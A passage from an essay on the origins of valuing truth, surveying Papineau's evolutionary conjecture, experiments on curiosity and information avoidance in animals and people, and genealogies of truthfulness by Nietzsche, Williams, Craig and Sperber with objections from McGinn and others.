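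Papineau thinks the second ability, means-end reasoning, was harder to acquire. He defines it as combining separate pieces of general knowledge to work out that a new action would be useful. Suppose an animal shakes fruit trees when it is hungry and throws things at bears. If a bear appears when there is nothing to throw, an animal without means-end reasoning cannot work out that it could shake a tree and throw the fruit, because it cannot combine the information behind its two habits. Papineau suspects that much human behaviour also relies on separate habits like these.

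It is unclear whether other animals can combine separate facts to decide what to do. Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues taught hungry rats that pressing a bar produced dry food and that pressing a lever produced a sugar solution. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. Although pressing the lever had never relieved their thirst, the rats pressed it, provided they had learned on another occasion that the solution was better for thirst than the dry food. They seem to have combined this with the fact that the lever produced the solution, but Papineau thinks they may simply have acquired a taste for the solution.

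He doesn't think means-end reasoning is purely a by-product, because some genetic change must have enabled its conclusions to change what a creature does. But once people had this ability and understood other minds, they needed no further evolution to look for better ways of finding things out. Their old habits of judgement continued alongside the new methods. For example, someone who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion will still point to the one that looks longer if told to pick the longer one quickly, but will bet a large sum that they are equal.

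### A gene for wanting the truth

All this explains how people can pursue truth, but not why they would want to. One possible reason is that people who act on true beliefs usually get what they want. But to seek truth for that reason, our ancestors would have had to think about their aims in general and notice how often success depended on being right. Papineau thinks this is a lot to expect of them. People who simply wanted the truth would have benefited without seeing the connection, as with food and other proximate goals. He therefore conjectures that selection favoured genes that made people desire truth for its own sake.

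By "desire" he means only that people deciding what to do tend to choose actions they expect to lead to true beliefs. He also doesn't suppose that any gene contains a blueprint for this tendency. Suppose some prehistoric person realised that getting at the truth was useful, and the practice spread through the band. Children who picked it up quickly would do better, so selection would favour any quirk of development that made it easier to learn. A gene behind such a quirk might be useless in a band without the practice. As the gene spread, people could develop more elaborate forms of the practice, which would give quick learners a further advantage.

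On this view, genes and culture both contribute to the desire for truth. This makes the conjecture more plausible but harder to test, because people who had learned to value truth entirely from those around them would behave much the same way. As evidence, Papineau points out that people investigate matters of no obvious practical concern, such as the origin of the universe, but he admits that culture alone might explain this. Arlo Costa calls Papineau's account "ingenious" but finds it sketchy in many crucial respects, and notes that Papineau has to postulate selection for the desire.

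Papineau also sees signs of selection in the concept of knowledge. Philosophers struggle to define it, yet ordinary people make detailed and widely consistent judgements about who knows what. He suggests that people evolved a detector for reliable sources of belief. For example, a hunter who asks whether his companion really knows which way the deer went is deciding whether to rely on him.

Like other quick mechanisms, such a detector would sometimes misfire, and Papineau thinks philosophers have already found examples. According to reliabilism, knowledge is roughly true belief that comes from a reliable method. Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Through this power, Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Many readers feel that Norman does not know this. Papineau thinks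 these feelings are illusions, like the unequal lines, and confirm that there is a detector. But people would have the same feelings if reliabilism were wrong about knowledge, so they are only weak evidence for a detector. A detector of reliable informants would also be useful to someone who cared about truth only for practical purposes, such as finding food.

### Are all truths worth wanting?

Some of Papineau's colleagues raised an objection they took from Peter Godfrey-Smith. Finding things out takes time and effort, and many truths are useless. Selection should therefore have balanced the value of truth against its relevance and the effort of finding it, rather than making people want truth as such. Selection can likewise favour an error that does little harm over a precaution that takes a lot of effort.

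Papineau replies that evolution often settles for less than the best design. Once people could reason about any subject, accurate information became so important that selection favoured seeking the truth regardless of its relevance or the effort required. He compares this with sexual desire. It might have been better for people to want only sex likely to produce healthy offspring, but selection gave them a simpler desire.

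This reply works only if our ancestors were very bad at guessing what would matter. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a person comes across twenty questions. Answering each one lowers fitness by 1 unit, and one of the answers will later raise it by 30. Someone who answers all twenty gains 10 overall, and someone who answers none gains nothing, so selection favours indiscriminate curiosity if nobody can tell in advance which answer will be useful. But someone with a rough sense of relevance, who answers only ten questions and includes the useful one nine times out of ten, gains 17 on average.

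People's curiosity seems to be selective. The concept of knowledge may cover irrelevant facts, such as how many blades of grass Papineau's man counts, but none of the onlookers wants to know the number. The concept is therefore poor evidence that people desire truth regardless of what it is about.

The evidence on time and effort is more favourable to Papineau. In an experiment reported in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026), people rated their curiosity about trivia questions, knowing whether getting the answer would take a little or a lot of time and effort. The difference had no apparent effect on their ratings, though the researchers still expected people to look for answers less often when it took more effort. Similarly, a hungry person still wants a meal after seeing its price, even if they decide not to buy it. If curiosity works the same way, the desire for an answer did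 not have to evolve to reflect the effort of getting it, because people can consider that effort when they decide what to do. This answers half of the objection better than the appeal to imperfect design.

### The concept of error

Crane holds that pursuing knowledge for its own sake requires a concept of error. He thinks language makes this concept easy to use, because speakers can tell one another that they are right or wrong. If so, the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake may be unique to humans, and he looks at studies of apes and children to see whether this is plausible.

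Human infants point at things they want, but they also point at things just to get an adult to look. According to the psychologist Michael Tomasello, apes never point for this second purpose, whether they live in the wild or with people. Crane speculates that the infants are showing something like pure curiosity, though he admits that this goes far beyond the evidence. An infant who points at a dog might instead just want someone to look at it with them.

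Other experiments bear more directly on the concept of error. Brian Hare and his colleagues found that a subordinate chimpanzee left food alone when a dominant one could also see it, but took the food when a barrier hid it from the dominant animal. Some researchers dispute that the subordinate knew what its rival could not see, but Crane supposes for the sake of argument that it did. Even then, it only had to recognise that its rival was ignorant, without understanding that another animal could believe something false, as children do when they predict where Sally will look.

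Later work makes the contrast less sharp. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and their colleagues showed apes films in which a person looked for something that had moved while the person was away. Many of the apes looked first at the place where the person would wrongly expect to find it. Perhaps they could do this without the full concept of a mistake, but we can no longer safely infer from apes' failures in earlier tests that they have no grasp of false belief.

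Crane suggests that disinterested curiosity may also come from the way children learn. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and children how to open a puzzle box with a tool to get a reward, and included a step that did nothing. The chimpanzees left out the useless step, while the children copied it. Crane suggests that a readiness to learn things without seeing their point may have allowed people to become interested in knowledge for its own sake. This readiness would certainly help children acquire the kind of truth-seeking practice that Papineau describes. But copying a pointless step shows that children trust their teacher, not that they care whether the step works.

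### The pleasure of an explanation

People can also be strongly motivated to find things out without thinking about error. The psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed in 1998 that explanation is to theorising what orgasm is to reproduction. People are uneasy when something puzzles them and feel a rush of pleasure when they find an explanation. These feelings lead them to explore and build theories, which are useful in the long run, whether or not anyone has that use in mind. But just as sex is pleasant even when nobody conceives, an explanation might be satisfying even if it is wrong.

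In *The Motivational Processes of Sense-Making*, Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein explain why people might need a drive to make sense of the world. To calculate the value of learning something, a person would have to imagine all the future situations in which it might be useful, and the number of situations grows exponentially as they look further ahead. The drive avoids this calculation by making understanding pleasant now. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare it to government subsidies for basic research. Private firms would do too little of this research alone, and nobody can predict which parts of it will be profitable.

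One hypothesis is that the brain measures how much sense an explanation makes by how far it compresses information. One example is the string GNIKAMESNES. Someone who sees only a jumble has to remember eleven letters, while someone who notices that it is "sensemaking" spelled backwards has to remember only the word and an instruction to reverse it. If every letter, word and instruction counts as one unit, the discovery shortens the description from eleven units to two, which makes nine units of sense. The discovery may be useless, but it is satisfying. A person who looks for such patterns everywhere will find some that do help to predict and control things.

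Compression can be calculated from information a person already has, without looking into the future. For the same reason, a false story can compress that information better than the truth does. Suppose milk turns sour in three houses in the week a stranger passes through the village. The real causes are a warm shed, a dirty pail and a sick cow. "The stranger did it" accounts for all three cases, while the truth takes three separate explanations. If more milk goes sour after the stranger has left, the story will need exceptions and lose its advantage. So the drive favours truth in the long run for people who keep collecting evidence and don't ignore cases that don't fit.

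Wojtowicz and colleagues give two reasons why many people do not meet that condition. People also want to make sense of things in a way that feels good, and they seem to consider interpretations one at a time, as with the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit but never both at once. Someone who has a satisfying story in mind may not compare it with a better one. The researchers use this to explain why conspiracy theories and hostility to science grew while the internet was giving people free access to good information. The drive to make sense of things mostly improves people's predictions, and it may well have evolved for that reason, but its reward does not depend on truth. For example, readers enjoy finding out who committed the crime in a detective novel, even though they know the story is fictional.

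### Paying to find out

Experiments can show how much people and animals want information they cannot use, but it is harder to show why they want it. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave two thirsty macaques a choice between two coloured targets on a screen. Whichever target a monkey looked at, it was equally likely to get a large or a small drink of water a few seconds later. Looking at one target brought up a symbol whose shape showed which drink was coming, while looking at the other brought up a symbol with a random shape. One monkey chose the informative target about 80 per cent of the time and the other almost always.

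Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka tested whether the monkeys wanted the information because they enjoyed the water more when they could get their mouths ready for it. They added a second symbol that always revealed the size of the drink well before it arrived, so the monkeys could choose only whether to find out at once or slightly later. The monkeys still chose to find out at once, and when the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, they switched to the newly informative one. The researchers also recorded from 47 neurons that seemed to release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning about rewards. Neurons that responded to the prospect of more water also responded to the prospect of information, and did so more strongly in the monkey that preferred information more.

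Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Bromberg-Martin later measured how much water macaques would give up to learn the result of a gamble early. According to the University of Rochester, where Blanchard and Hayden worked, the monkeys chose a gamble that revealed its result immediately over one that made them wait, even when the winnings were up to 25 per cent smaller. They were more eager to know the result when they stood to win more.

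These monkeys' choices don't show that they valued knowledge. A monkey waiting for its drink has no false belief to correct. It is uncertain, and it may find uncertainty unpleasant. Or it may enjoy good news. Suppose a sign of a large drink gives the monkey 3 units of pleasure, a sign of a small one takes away 1, and a random sign does neither. The informative target then gives an average of 1 unit more than the other, even if the monkey is indifferent to uncertainty. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka mention both possibilities and say they cannot tell from their study which is correct.

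The preference is widespread. *To know or not to know* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments of this type in which humans, monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings chose the informative option. Goldfish showed no preference, and nobody had yet tested an invertebrate. Pigeons and starlings chose the informative option even when it gave them only a fifth as much food as the alternative, but rats stopped choosing it when they had to give up a great deal of food.

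Animals in nature can usually act on such information, which may explain why they want it in the laboratory. Suppose one kind of feeding place has food 20 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. The food takes ten seconds to appear, and a bird learns immediately whether any is coming at the first kind but not at the second. In the laboratory it has to wait either way, so it gets a meal every fifty seconds from the first kind and every twenty from the second. In the wild it could leave as soon as it learned that no food was coming. If new places were easy to find, it would then get a meal about every ten seconds from the first kind. So preferring the first kind would get a bird more food in the wild but less in the laboratory. Marco Vasconcelos and his colleagues explained the starlings' choices along these lines. If they are right, the birds are after food, and their preference is weak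 evidence that they value information.

Other experiments separate the desire to end uncertainty from the enjoyment of good news. Pigeons do not seem to want signals that only ever mean no food, although these also reduce uncertainty. Rats, however, still prefer the informative option when no conspicuous signal accompanies the good news. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, monkeys looked for a second signal about their reward even when the first had left no uncertainty, and their licking showed that they knew what was coming. They cannot have been reducing uncertainty then, though uncertainty did guide some of their looking. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that the different motives may operate together, and that the best evidence for curiosity like ours comes from macaques.

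*Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that mice too will give something up for advance information. About 20 per cent of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, behaved differently when the mice expected information. The longer a mouse had to wait for its drink, the more often it chose to know. This fits a dislike of uncertainty, but the mice may also have chosen to know because a longer wait gave them more time to look forward to the drink.

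These results suggest that an appetite for information is much older than the concept of truth. If so, Papineau's gene could have attached that appetite to the new concept instead of creating a desire from nothing. People who already wanted to find things out would then also have come to want not to be wrong.

### What people will risk

The volunteers who accepted painful heat to learn the result of a coin toss behaved much like the monkeys, and their motives are just as hard to identify. In *The value of what's to come*, volunteers who were waiting for a rewarding picture could choose "Find out now" or "Keep it secret". The chance of the reward ranged from 5 to 95 per cent and the wait from one to forty seconds. Uncertainty is the same at 5 per cent as at 95, but volunteers have far more to look forward to at 95, so the design can separate a wish to resolve uncertainty from the pleasure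 of anticipation. The researchers concluded that this pleasure drove the preference for finding out. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* offers a similar account of Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's monkeys.

Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019), in *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, let people look at the prize from only one of two lotteries. Participants received both prizes from a randomly chosen round, whichever one they had looked at, so the information could not affect their earnings. Some people tended to ask about the prize they were less sure of, and others about the one likely to be larger. The same request for information can therefore come from a dislike of uncertainty in one person and a liking for good news in another.

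Neither motive explains curiosity about magic tricks very well. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would risk electric shocks for trivial knowledge. In an early version described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, hungry volunteers watched magic tricks or saw pictures of tempting food, and then a lottery wheel showed them the odds of a gamble. Winning made them more likely to learn how the trick worked or to eat the food at the end of the experiment, and losing made them more likely to receive a mild shock. Volunteers accepted the gamble for the secrets of the tricks as well as for food. Brain scans showed that both kinds of decision involved the striatum, a region associated with reward.

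Someone who wonders about a magic trick knows that the coin did not really vanish and wants to know what happened to it, even with no prize at stake. This curiosity looks more like a wish to have the right answer than anything in the lottery experiments does. However, a drive to make sense of things would also produce it. An experimenter could tell the two apart by offering viewers a choice between a neat explanation that might be false and a clumsy one that was certainly true.

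Some of the information people seek is unpleasant. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* found that brain regions associated with reward were active when people chose to look at images of death, violence or harm. The researchers warn against concluding that the choice was rewarding, because these regions also take part in many other processes. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) studied people who wanted to know what would have happened if they had chosen differently. They scanned volunteers playing a version of a game in which players pump up a balloon to earn more money but lose it if the balloon bursts. Someone who stops pumping may want to know how much further they could have gone, though the answer can only bring regret or relief.

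The pleasure of anticipation does not explain this curiosity, because the player has already missed the prize. The player may hope to learn something for the next balloon. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is an urge to know that does not depend on expecting to feel better. FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, in *The seductive lure of curiosity*, note that people ask for information that has bad emotional consequences, and they treat information as a reward that can strongly attract people in its own right. Psychologists have long known that people can want something without enjoying it, most obviously in addiction. If curiosity works like this, it is a poor guide to what people think is worth knowing.

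### Preferring not to know

People also deliberately avoid information. *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), by Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero, reports two representative surveys in Germany and Spain. Between 85 and 90 per cent of respondents would not want to know in advance about unhappy events, such as when their partner would die. Between 40 and 70 per cent preferred not to know about pleasant ones, such as what they were getting for Christmas. Only 1 per cent consistently wanted to know. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers are hard to reconcile with a general dislike of uncertainty.

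Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff offered people real choices in *Fantasy and Dread* (2017). In one experiment, participants could pay to learn a lottery result early, and they were more likely to do so when the prize was larger, much like Blanchard's monkeys. In another, they could pay to avoid a test for the herpes virus HSV-1 or the more widely feared HSV-2, and they were three times as likely to avoid the HSV-2 test. The result could have affected what they did next, so those who avoided it let their feelings outweigh information that was both true and useful.

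These experiments count against the idea that people want the truth on every subject, however it makes them feel. People may still desire truth, just as someone who puts off an unpleasant meal can still have an appetite. The experiments also don't show that people prefer falsehood. Someone may refuse a blood test because they expect the result to be right and know they would have to believe it once they saw it. If they could believe whatever they liked, they would have no reason to avoid the test.

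People may still care about getting things right even when they aren't curious. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because participants only had to decide whether to receive information that was generally accurate. A better test would be whether people check an answer they already have and like. Checking takes effort, revives a doubt they had settled, and may spoil good news. If someone checks when nothing practical depends on the answer, a dislike of uncertainty or a desire for pleasant feelings wouldn't explain this well. They may simply want to be right, or they may worry about what others would think if they were wrong.

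## Could valuing truth have arisen from the needs of social life?

Caring about truth may have begun with worries about reputation, like those of a person who checks an answer mainly for fear of looking foolish. People have to rely on what others tell them, so each has a reason to want others to be careful and honest, and to demand it. On this view, people learned to value truth by living under these demands, whether or not selection also gave them the desire for truth that Papineau proposes.

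Philosophers who defend this view usually offer a genealogy, a historical or imagined story of how a value came about, meant to show what the value does for people. Friedrich Nietzsche sketched one in notebooks from 1872 onwards and in the essay *On Truth and Lie in an Extramoral Sense* (1873). The English philosopher Bernard Williams developed another in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002).

### From the fear of liars to a duty

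Nietzsche rejected Aristotle's view that people naturally desire to know. He thought people had used their intellects mainly to deceive one another, which made it hard to explain how anyone came to have an honest wish for truth. In *Nietzsche's English Genealogy of Truthfulness*, Queloz (2021) pieces together a six-step explanation from Nietzsche's early writings.

Valuing truth could have begun when people who wanted to live together agreed to stop fighting and to use common names for things. This made lying possible, because a liar uses the agreed words to make something unreal seem real. Someone could now say that a ford was shallow when it was deep.

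Next, people start to want the truth, but only for its results. They object to being deceived because it can harm them, as it does the traveller who drowns at the ford. They are indifferent to truths that don't affect them. They also learn to mistrust themselves, since a traveller who overestimates their own strength may drown too.

This kind of prudence gives people a reason to seek the truth but not to tell it, because most of the benefit of an honest report goes to the hearer. In the third step, Nietzsche turns from the individual to the group. A group whose members constantly fear one another's lies cannot cooperate, so it imposes a duty to be truthful and shuts out people who do harm by breaking it. The threat of exclusion gives even a selfish person some reason to be honest. The duty also covers self-deception, because an informant who has fooled himself is as unhelpful as a liar. And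 it requires people to be fairly steady in their beliefs and wishes, since others use these to predict what they will do. But Nietzsche thought people owed such honesty mainly to equals within their own group, and that it was naive to expect them to reveal everything.

In the last three steps, people come to value truthfulness beyond its original purpose. They keep up the habit for centuries and forget what it was for. They come to feel that they must never break it, and so they turn it into a virtue, which they admire more when they see everyone shun liars. Finally, they demand truthfulness even where nobody needs it. Nietzsche called this a "metastasis". He thought people even came to expect nature to be truthful to them, as a neighbour should be.

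The forgetting is the least convincing step. Nietzsche later ridiculed explanations of this type in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), because people who benefit from a practice every day are unlikely to forget that it is useful. But the explanation may not need this step. According to the philosopher Paul Horwich, societies teach a general concern for truth because most truths are useful and a simple rule works better than one with exceptions. Children who learn the rule without the reason will value truth for its own sake, even if their teachers remember the reason.

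Queloz distinguishes three attitudes to truth. A person may value truth only as a means to something else. They may value it for its own sake, but weigh it against other things they value. Or they may put it above everything else, like a scholar who sacrifices his whole life to his studies, or someone who feels obliged to tell a murderer where his victim is hiding. Queloz argues that Nietzsche's early story would justify the first two attitudes, because a group needs its members to be truthful and they are more dependable if they think of truthfulness as a virtue, but that it would not justify the third.

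### Truth at any price

Nietzsche examines this extreme attitude in section 344 of *The Gay Science*, *In what way we, too, are still pious*, which he added in 1887. He observes that scientists are supposed to hold their convictions only as hypotheses, open to testing, yet they don't treat their starting conviction, that "nothing is more necessary than truth", this way. He asks where they got it.

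Nietzsche argues that the conviction that truth matters more than anything else cannot have come from prudence. Being deceived is dangerous, but trust is sometimes more useful than suspicion, and untruth is often useful too. People who constantly noticed this could never have reached that conviction. He thinks it must come instead from a moral resolve, "I will not deceive, not even myself". He suspects that this resolve is hostile to life, which seems to depend on error and illusion, and he traces the resolve to the belief of Plato and of Christianity that truth is divine. This is why he calls godless scientists "still pious".

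Jenkins (2012), in *Nietzsche's Questions Concerning the Will to Truth*, defines this "will to truth" as a commitment to follow evidence and argument on every subject, whatever the consequences. He finds a gap in Nietzsche's argument. Even if some false beliefs are useful, it may still be prudent to follow the evidence everywhere, because nobody can follow the rule of believing only what is beneficial. A woman who wanted to keep only her helpful illusions about her health would first have to find out how ill she was, and by then it would be too late to keep them. People might also have adopted the policy because they mistakenly thought it useful.

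Jenkins also doubts that a duty not to deceive could produce the will to truth. Someone can avoid telling lies without trying to find out what is true. He thinks Nietzsche had a broader idea of morality in mind, one modelled on the self-denial of Christian ascetics.

So Nietzsche has not shown that usefulness could not have given rise to an unconditional will to truth. He has a stronger case that usefulness does not justify it. Someone who keeps investigating once it is clear that the answer will only do harm cannot defend this by saying that truth is usually useful. They would have to show that it is better never to make exceptions, and Jenkins argues only that this may be so.

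### Pooling information

Williams wrote *Truth and Truthfulness* partly against philosophers such as Richard Rorty, who thought people would be better off without talk of truth. Williams thought that anyone who understands what it is to believe or assert something already has the concept of truth, and that this concept is the same everywhere. But people can stop caring about finding and sharing the truth, at least on some subjects, so instead of offering a theory of what truth is, he set out to show what they would lose by doing so.

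Queloz (2018) explains in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* that Williams starts from an imagined "State of Nature", a small society with a common language but no writing and little technology. Its members need to know about the dangers and opportunities around them, but nobody can be everywhere. Someone on a hill can see a storm approaching, while someone by the river knows that the water has risen, so they all do better if they pool what they know.

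A good contributor to the pool needs two dispositions, which Williams calls Accuracy and Sincerity. Accuracy is the care a person takes to get their beliefs right, including resisting wishful thinking. Sincerity is the disposition to tell others what one believes. The woman on the hill is no use to the others if she mistakes smoke for a storm cloud because she didn't look carefully, or if she sees the storm and says the sky is clear.

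Williams took the method from Edward Craig, who applied it to the concept of knowledge in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990). Craig asked why people would need such a concept and answered that they need to pick out good informants. Someone who wants to know whether a tiger is nearby should ask a person who is likely to be right and whom others can recognise as likely to be right. Craig's account is close to Papineau's idea of a detector for reliable sources, but it doesn't depend on genes. It also helps to explain why many readers deny that Norman, the unwitting clairvoyant, knows where the President is. Nobody, including Norman, can tell that he is a good informant. Craig mostly asked whether an informant is in a position to know, and Williams added the question of whether the informant will be honest.

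### The informant who lies when lying pays

Suppose Ada climbs the hill every morning and reports which trees have ripe fruit. She is honest only because she understands that everybody gains when people can rely on one another. Usually she tells the truth, because it takes no effort and other people tell her useful things in return. But when she finds a tree with only a little fruit, she says it is bare and goes back later by herself. She reasons that one lie that nobody will discover won't destroy the custom of telling the truth.

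Ada is probably right about each lie. But suppose, with invented figures, that lying benefits her on four mornings out of ten. A hearer gains 2 units by acting on a true report and loses 4 by acting on a false one, because they pass up good fruit and go hungry. Someone who always believes Ada gains 12 units from her six true reports and loses 16 from her four lies, so they would do better to ignore her. Since they cannot tell her honest mornings from the others, they also lose the benefit of her true reports, and Ada can no longer influence anyone. If everyone reasons as she does, there will be no pool of information left.

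Ada already knows that honesty is useful, so reminding her does not help. Her neighbours need her to tell the truth even when it does her no good, and she will do so reliably only if she cares about truthfulness for its own sake. Accuracy raises the same problem. If Ada isn't sure about a distant tree, she has to walk over and look again, but most of the benefit goes to other people. In Williams's phrase, people get the benefits of truthfulness by being "bloody-minded rather than benefit-minded".

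Queloz calls this "self-effacing functionality". A practice has it if it is useful only because people engage in it for reasons that do not depend on its being useful each time, and if this helps explain why they have those reasons. He contrasts truthfulness with eating sweet fruit, which people do because they like it but could still do for their health if they stopped liking it. People in Ada's village cannot replace a love of honesty with an interest in its benefits, because that interest leads them to lie.

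The word "only" makes this claim too strong. With the same figures, it is worth believing Ada as long as she lies on fewer than a third of mornings. Her neighbours could also check some of the trees and punish her for lying, which would give her a selfish reason to lie less often. Queloz concedes that a society that systematically gave material rewards for truthfulness could in principle manage without people who value it for its own sake. The argument does show that such people are most useful when others can't easily check what they say, which is also when people most need informants.

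### Trust and suspicion

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2001), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Testimony and Argumentation*, asks what natural selection would do with speakers and hearers who each pursue their own interests. He sets out what each of them stands to gain or lose when one person tells another something:

| | The hearer trusts | The hearer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is truthful | Both gain | The speaker wastes effort, the hearer gains nothing |
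| The speaker is untruthful | The speaker gains, the hearer loses | The speaker wastes effort, the hearer gains nothing |

Speakers gain from being believed whether or not what they say is true, but hearers gain from believing only what is true. If hearers always trusted, speakers could exploit them, and if they never trusted, they would learn nothing from others and speakers would have no reason to talk. Sperber concludes that neither constant honesty nor constant trust is stable. Hearers do best to match their trust to the speaker, the situation and the topic. In 2010 he and several colleagues called this wariness "epistemic vigilance".

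This account differs from Thomas Reid's view that God gave people matching dispositions to speak the truth and to believe what others tell them. It also differs from an early paper by the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, which described animal signals as attempts to manipulate the receiver. If signals were only manipulation, receivers would evolve to ignore them. Sperber thinks communication has lasted because both sides gain from it on average, although their interests only partly overlap. Ada wants her neighbours to know about most of the trees, but they want to know about all of them.

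Sperber agrees that honesty is often the best choice, since people talk to the same companions again and again and need to keep their good name, but he thinks there are exceptions. Some lies are more believable than the truth, and a powerful person may value a flatterer's loyalty more than his accuracy. Listeners also lose useful information if they ignore a known liar. A shopper cheated by one grocer can go to another, but Ada may be the only one who has been up the hill, and she lies about only a few things. This is why people go on believing relatives, colleagues and politicians who have occasionally lied to them, although even a speaker who never lied would not win complete trust.

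Hearers have several ways to decide how much to trust a speaker. They can look for signs of insincerity, although speakers can partly fake sincerity, and they can trust friends more than enemies. They can also check whether a story agrees with itself and with what they already know, and a liar finds it increasingly hard to keep a story consistent. This checking takes a lot of mental effort, and Sperber thinks an animal that relied only on its own senses would have little use for it, since its senses are usually accurate enough. He therefore expects it to be an adaptation to human communication and says he would be surprised to find it in another species.

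Once hearers check for consistency, speakers benefit from displaying it. Sperber suggests that words such as "therefore" and "but" may have come into use as tools of persuasion in an arms race, in which hearers became better at examining arguments and speakers at constructing them. Reasoning would then have evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge what others say. Because hearers can't check everything, speakers can still benefit from offering a bad argument that looks like a good one. Sperber expects a significant proportion of the beliefs people get from others to be false even when communication is working as it evolved to.

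Vigilance helps explain part of valuing truth. People who want reliable information will resent being misled and demand accuracy from others. But Ada could do all this and still lie about the trees. Sperber adds that even a liar has to appear truthful, because otherwise nobody would believe the lie. Speakers and hearers therefore both openly accept that people should tell the truth, even if it isn't always in the speaker's interest.

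The pressure to appear honest may make some people really honest, since someone who always means what they say has no false story to keep consistent. On Sperber's account, though, selection would more likely produce people who are mostly honest but sometimes tell a convenient lie. The stricter honesty that Williams describes would need a further explanation. It might benefit the honest person, for example because neighbours share more with people they can trust, or moral education might keep people honest even when it doesn't benefit them.

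### What an imagined history can show

Unlike Sperber's account, Williams's is not a hypothesis about natural selection. Williams insists that the State of Nature "is not the Pleistocene", the period of the ice ages in which much of human evolution took place, and says it need not even be possible. Queloz compares it to a model that leaves out most features of any real society to make clear how a few things depend on one another. The model shows that people who depend on one another's information need some form of Accuracy and Sincerity, so we should expect to find some form of both in every human society. It does not show whether people inherit them genetically or learn them from parents or priests.

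Showing that a society needs a trait is not enough to explain how its members came to have it. For selection to explain truthfulness, some of our ancestors must have been more truthful than others, passed this on to their children, and left more descendants because of it. Williams's model makes the last condition harder to believe. If honesty mostly benefits other people, then in a village of honest people Ada should do better than her neighbours, and selection should favour her descendants. Selection would favour the honest only if they also gained in some way, for example because the people they helped were relatives, or because everyone avoided known liars.

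Different evidence also bears on the two kinds of account. Fossils could not refute Williams's account, but it would be weaker if a society shared information well for generations although its members were honest only for rewards. Sperber's hypothesis would be in doubt if animals that do not exchange arguments turned out to check messages for consistency. Nietzsche's early story is harder to classify. Queloz reads it as a model like Williams's, but if Nietzsche meant it as a guess about what really happened, he needed historical evidence that he did not offer.

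The need to share information also does not account for much of our concern for truth. It explains why people want the truth about storms and fruit trees, but not why they want it about the distance to Orion. Nietzsche filled this gap with his "metastasis". Williams thought philosophers had to turn to history. He argued that people began to demand the truth about the distant past around the time of Thucydides, the Greek historian of the fifth century BC, and that Romantic writers turned Sincerity into the ideal of being true to oneself. The appetite for useless information that people share with monkeys and pigeons may explain some of the rest. A society that taught its children to be careful and honest would have given them a standard for judging such information.

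### Objections to Williams

The most damaging charge against Williams seems to be that he commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging something by where it came from. The philosopher Colin Koopman makes this charge, and Thomas Nagel found it puzzling that a genealogy could justify anything. Nietzsche recognized this mistake in the next section of *We Fearless Ones*, the fifth book of *The Gay Science*. He writes that even if a morality grew out of an error, that doesn't settle what it is worth, just as a medicine's value doesn't depend on what the patient thinks about medicine.

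On Queloz's reading, the charge misses Williams because his argument depends on how truthfulness serves needs that people still have, not on where truthfulness came from. Even if Williams's story were entirely false, people would still be in different places and would still need to believe one another. Queloz adds that the genealogy also supports truthfulness by revealing nothing about it that would embarrass people who value it, and by relating their value to ordinary human needs without appealing to the supernatural.

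In a 2003 review, Colin McGinn objected that showing what truthfulness is useful for can only give it instrumental value. Williams had admitted that his argument shows only that people need to treat truthfulness as if it were intrinsically good. Queloz replies that Williams was defending the intrinsic value truthfulness already has, not trying to give it one. For Williams, something is intrinsically good if people need, or nearly need, to treat it as such for basic human purposes and can make sense of doing so. The ancient Greeks made sense of truthfulness through honour and shame, and later societies connected it with freedom and self-respect. Williams thinks that if both conditions hold, it would be odd to ask whether truthfulness is *really* an intrinsic good, because nothing further could make it one.

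This reply will not satisfy a realist about value, who thinks that being good in itself involves something further, so that people could all need to treat a thing as good in itself when it is not. Suppose a small nation could survive only if its soldiers regarded dying for it as good in itself, and they could connect this with ideas of courage and loyalty. Many people would say the soldiers' belief was useful, but not that this made it true. Williams could answer that this is not a basic need of all human beings. The need for truthfulness is indeed more widespread, but it is not clear why that should turn a useful attitude into a correct one. McGinn's objection therefore succeeds if realism is true and fails if Williams is right about what intrinsic value is.

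McGinn also accused Williams of utilitarianism in disguise. Utilitarians hold that only well-being matters in itself, and some of them advise people to treat honesty as good in itself because this produces more well-being. Williams famously criticized this advice because he thought that people who reflected on it would have to believe both that truthfulness is intrinsically valuable and that it is only instrumentally valuable. Queloz replies that Williams can drop the "only", since he does not claim that well-being alone has value. On this view, truthfulness is valuable in itself, and it is also useful that people think so. This usefulness helps explain why they value truthfulness, but their reason for being truthful is still that it is good.

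McGinn's remaining objection is that if the benefits justify truthfulness, nobody needs the story. Queloz answers that a plain list of benefits would misrepresent honest people, who mostly tell the truth for other reasons. The State of Nature explains why they must have other motives, and history explains which ones they have. His answer shows that the argument needs a step about motives, but not that this step has to be a story. Ada's case makes the same point without describing how anyone first became honest. The story helps present the argument, but McGinn is right that it adds little to the justification.

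The argument does not give everyone a reason to be truthful. Ada can accept all of it and go on lying, because it shows only that people in general need to value truthfulness. Queloz grants this and says the genealogy is for people who already value truthfulness to some degree and want to know whether they can do so with confidence.

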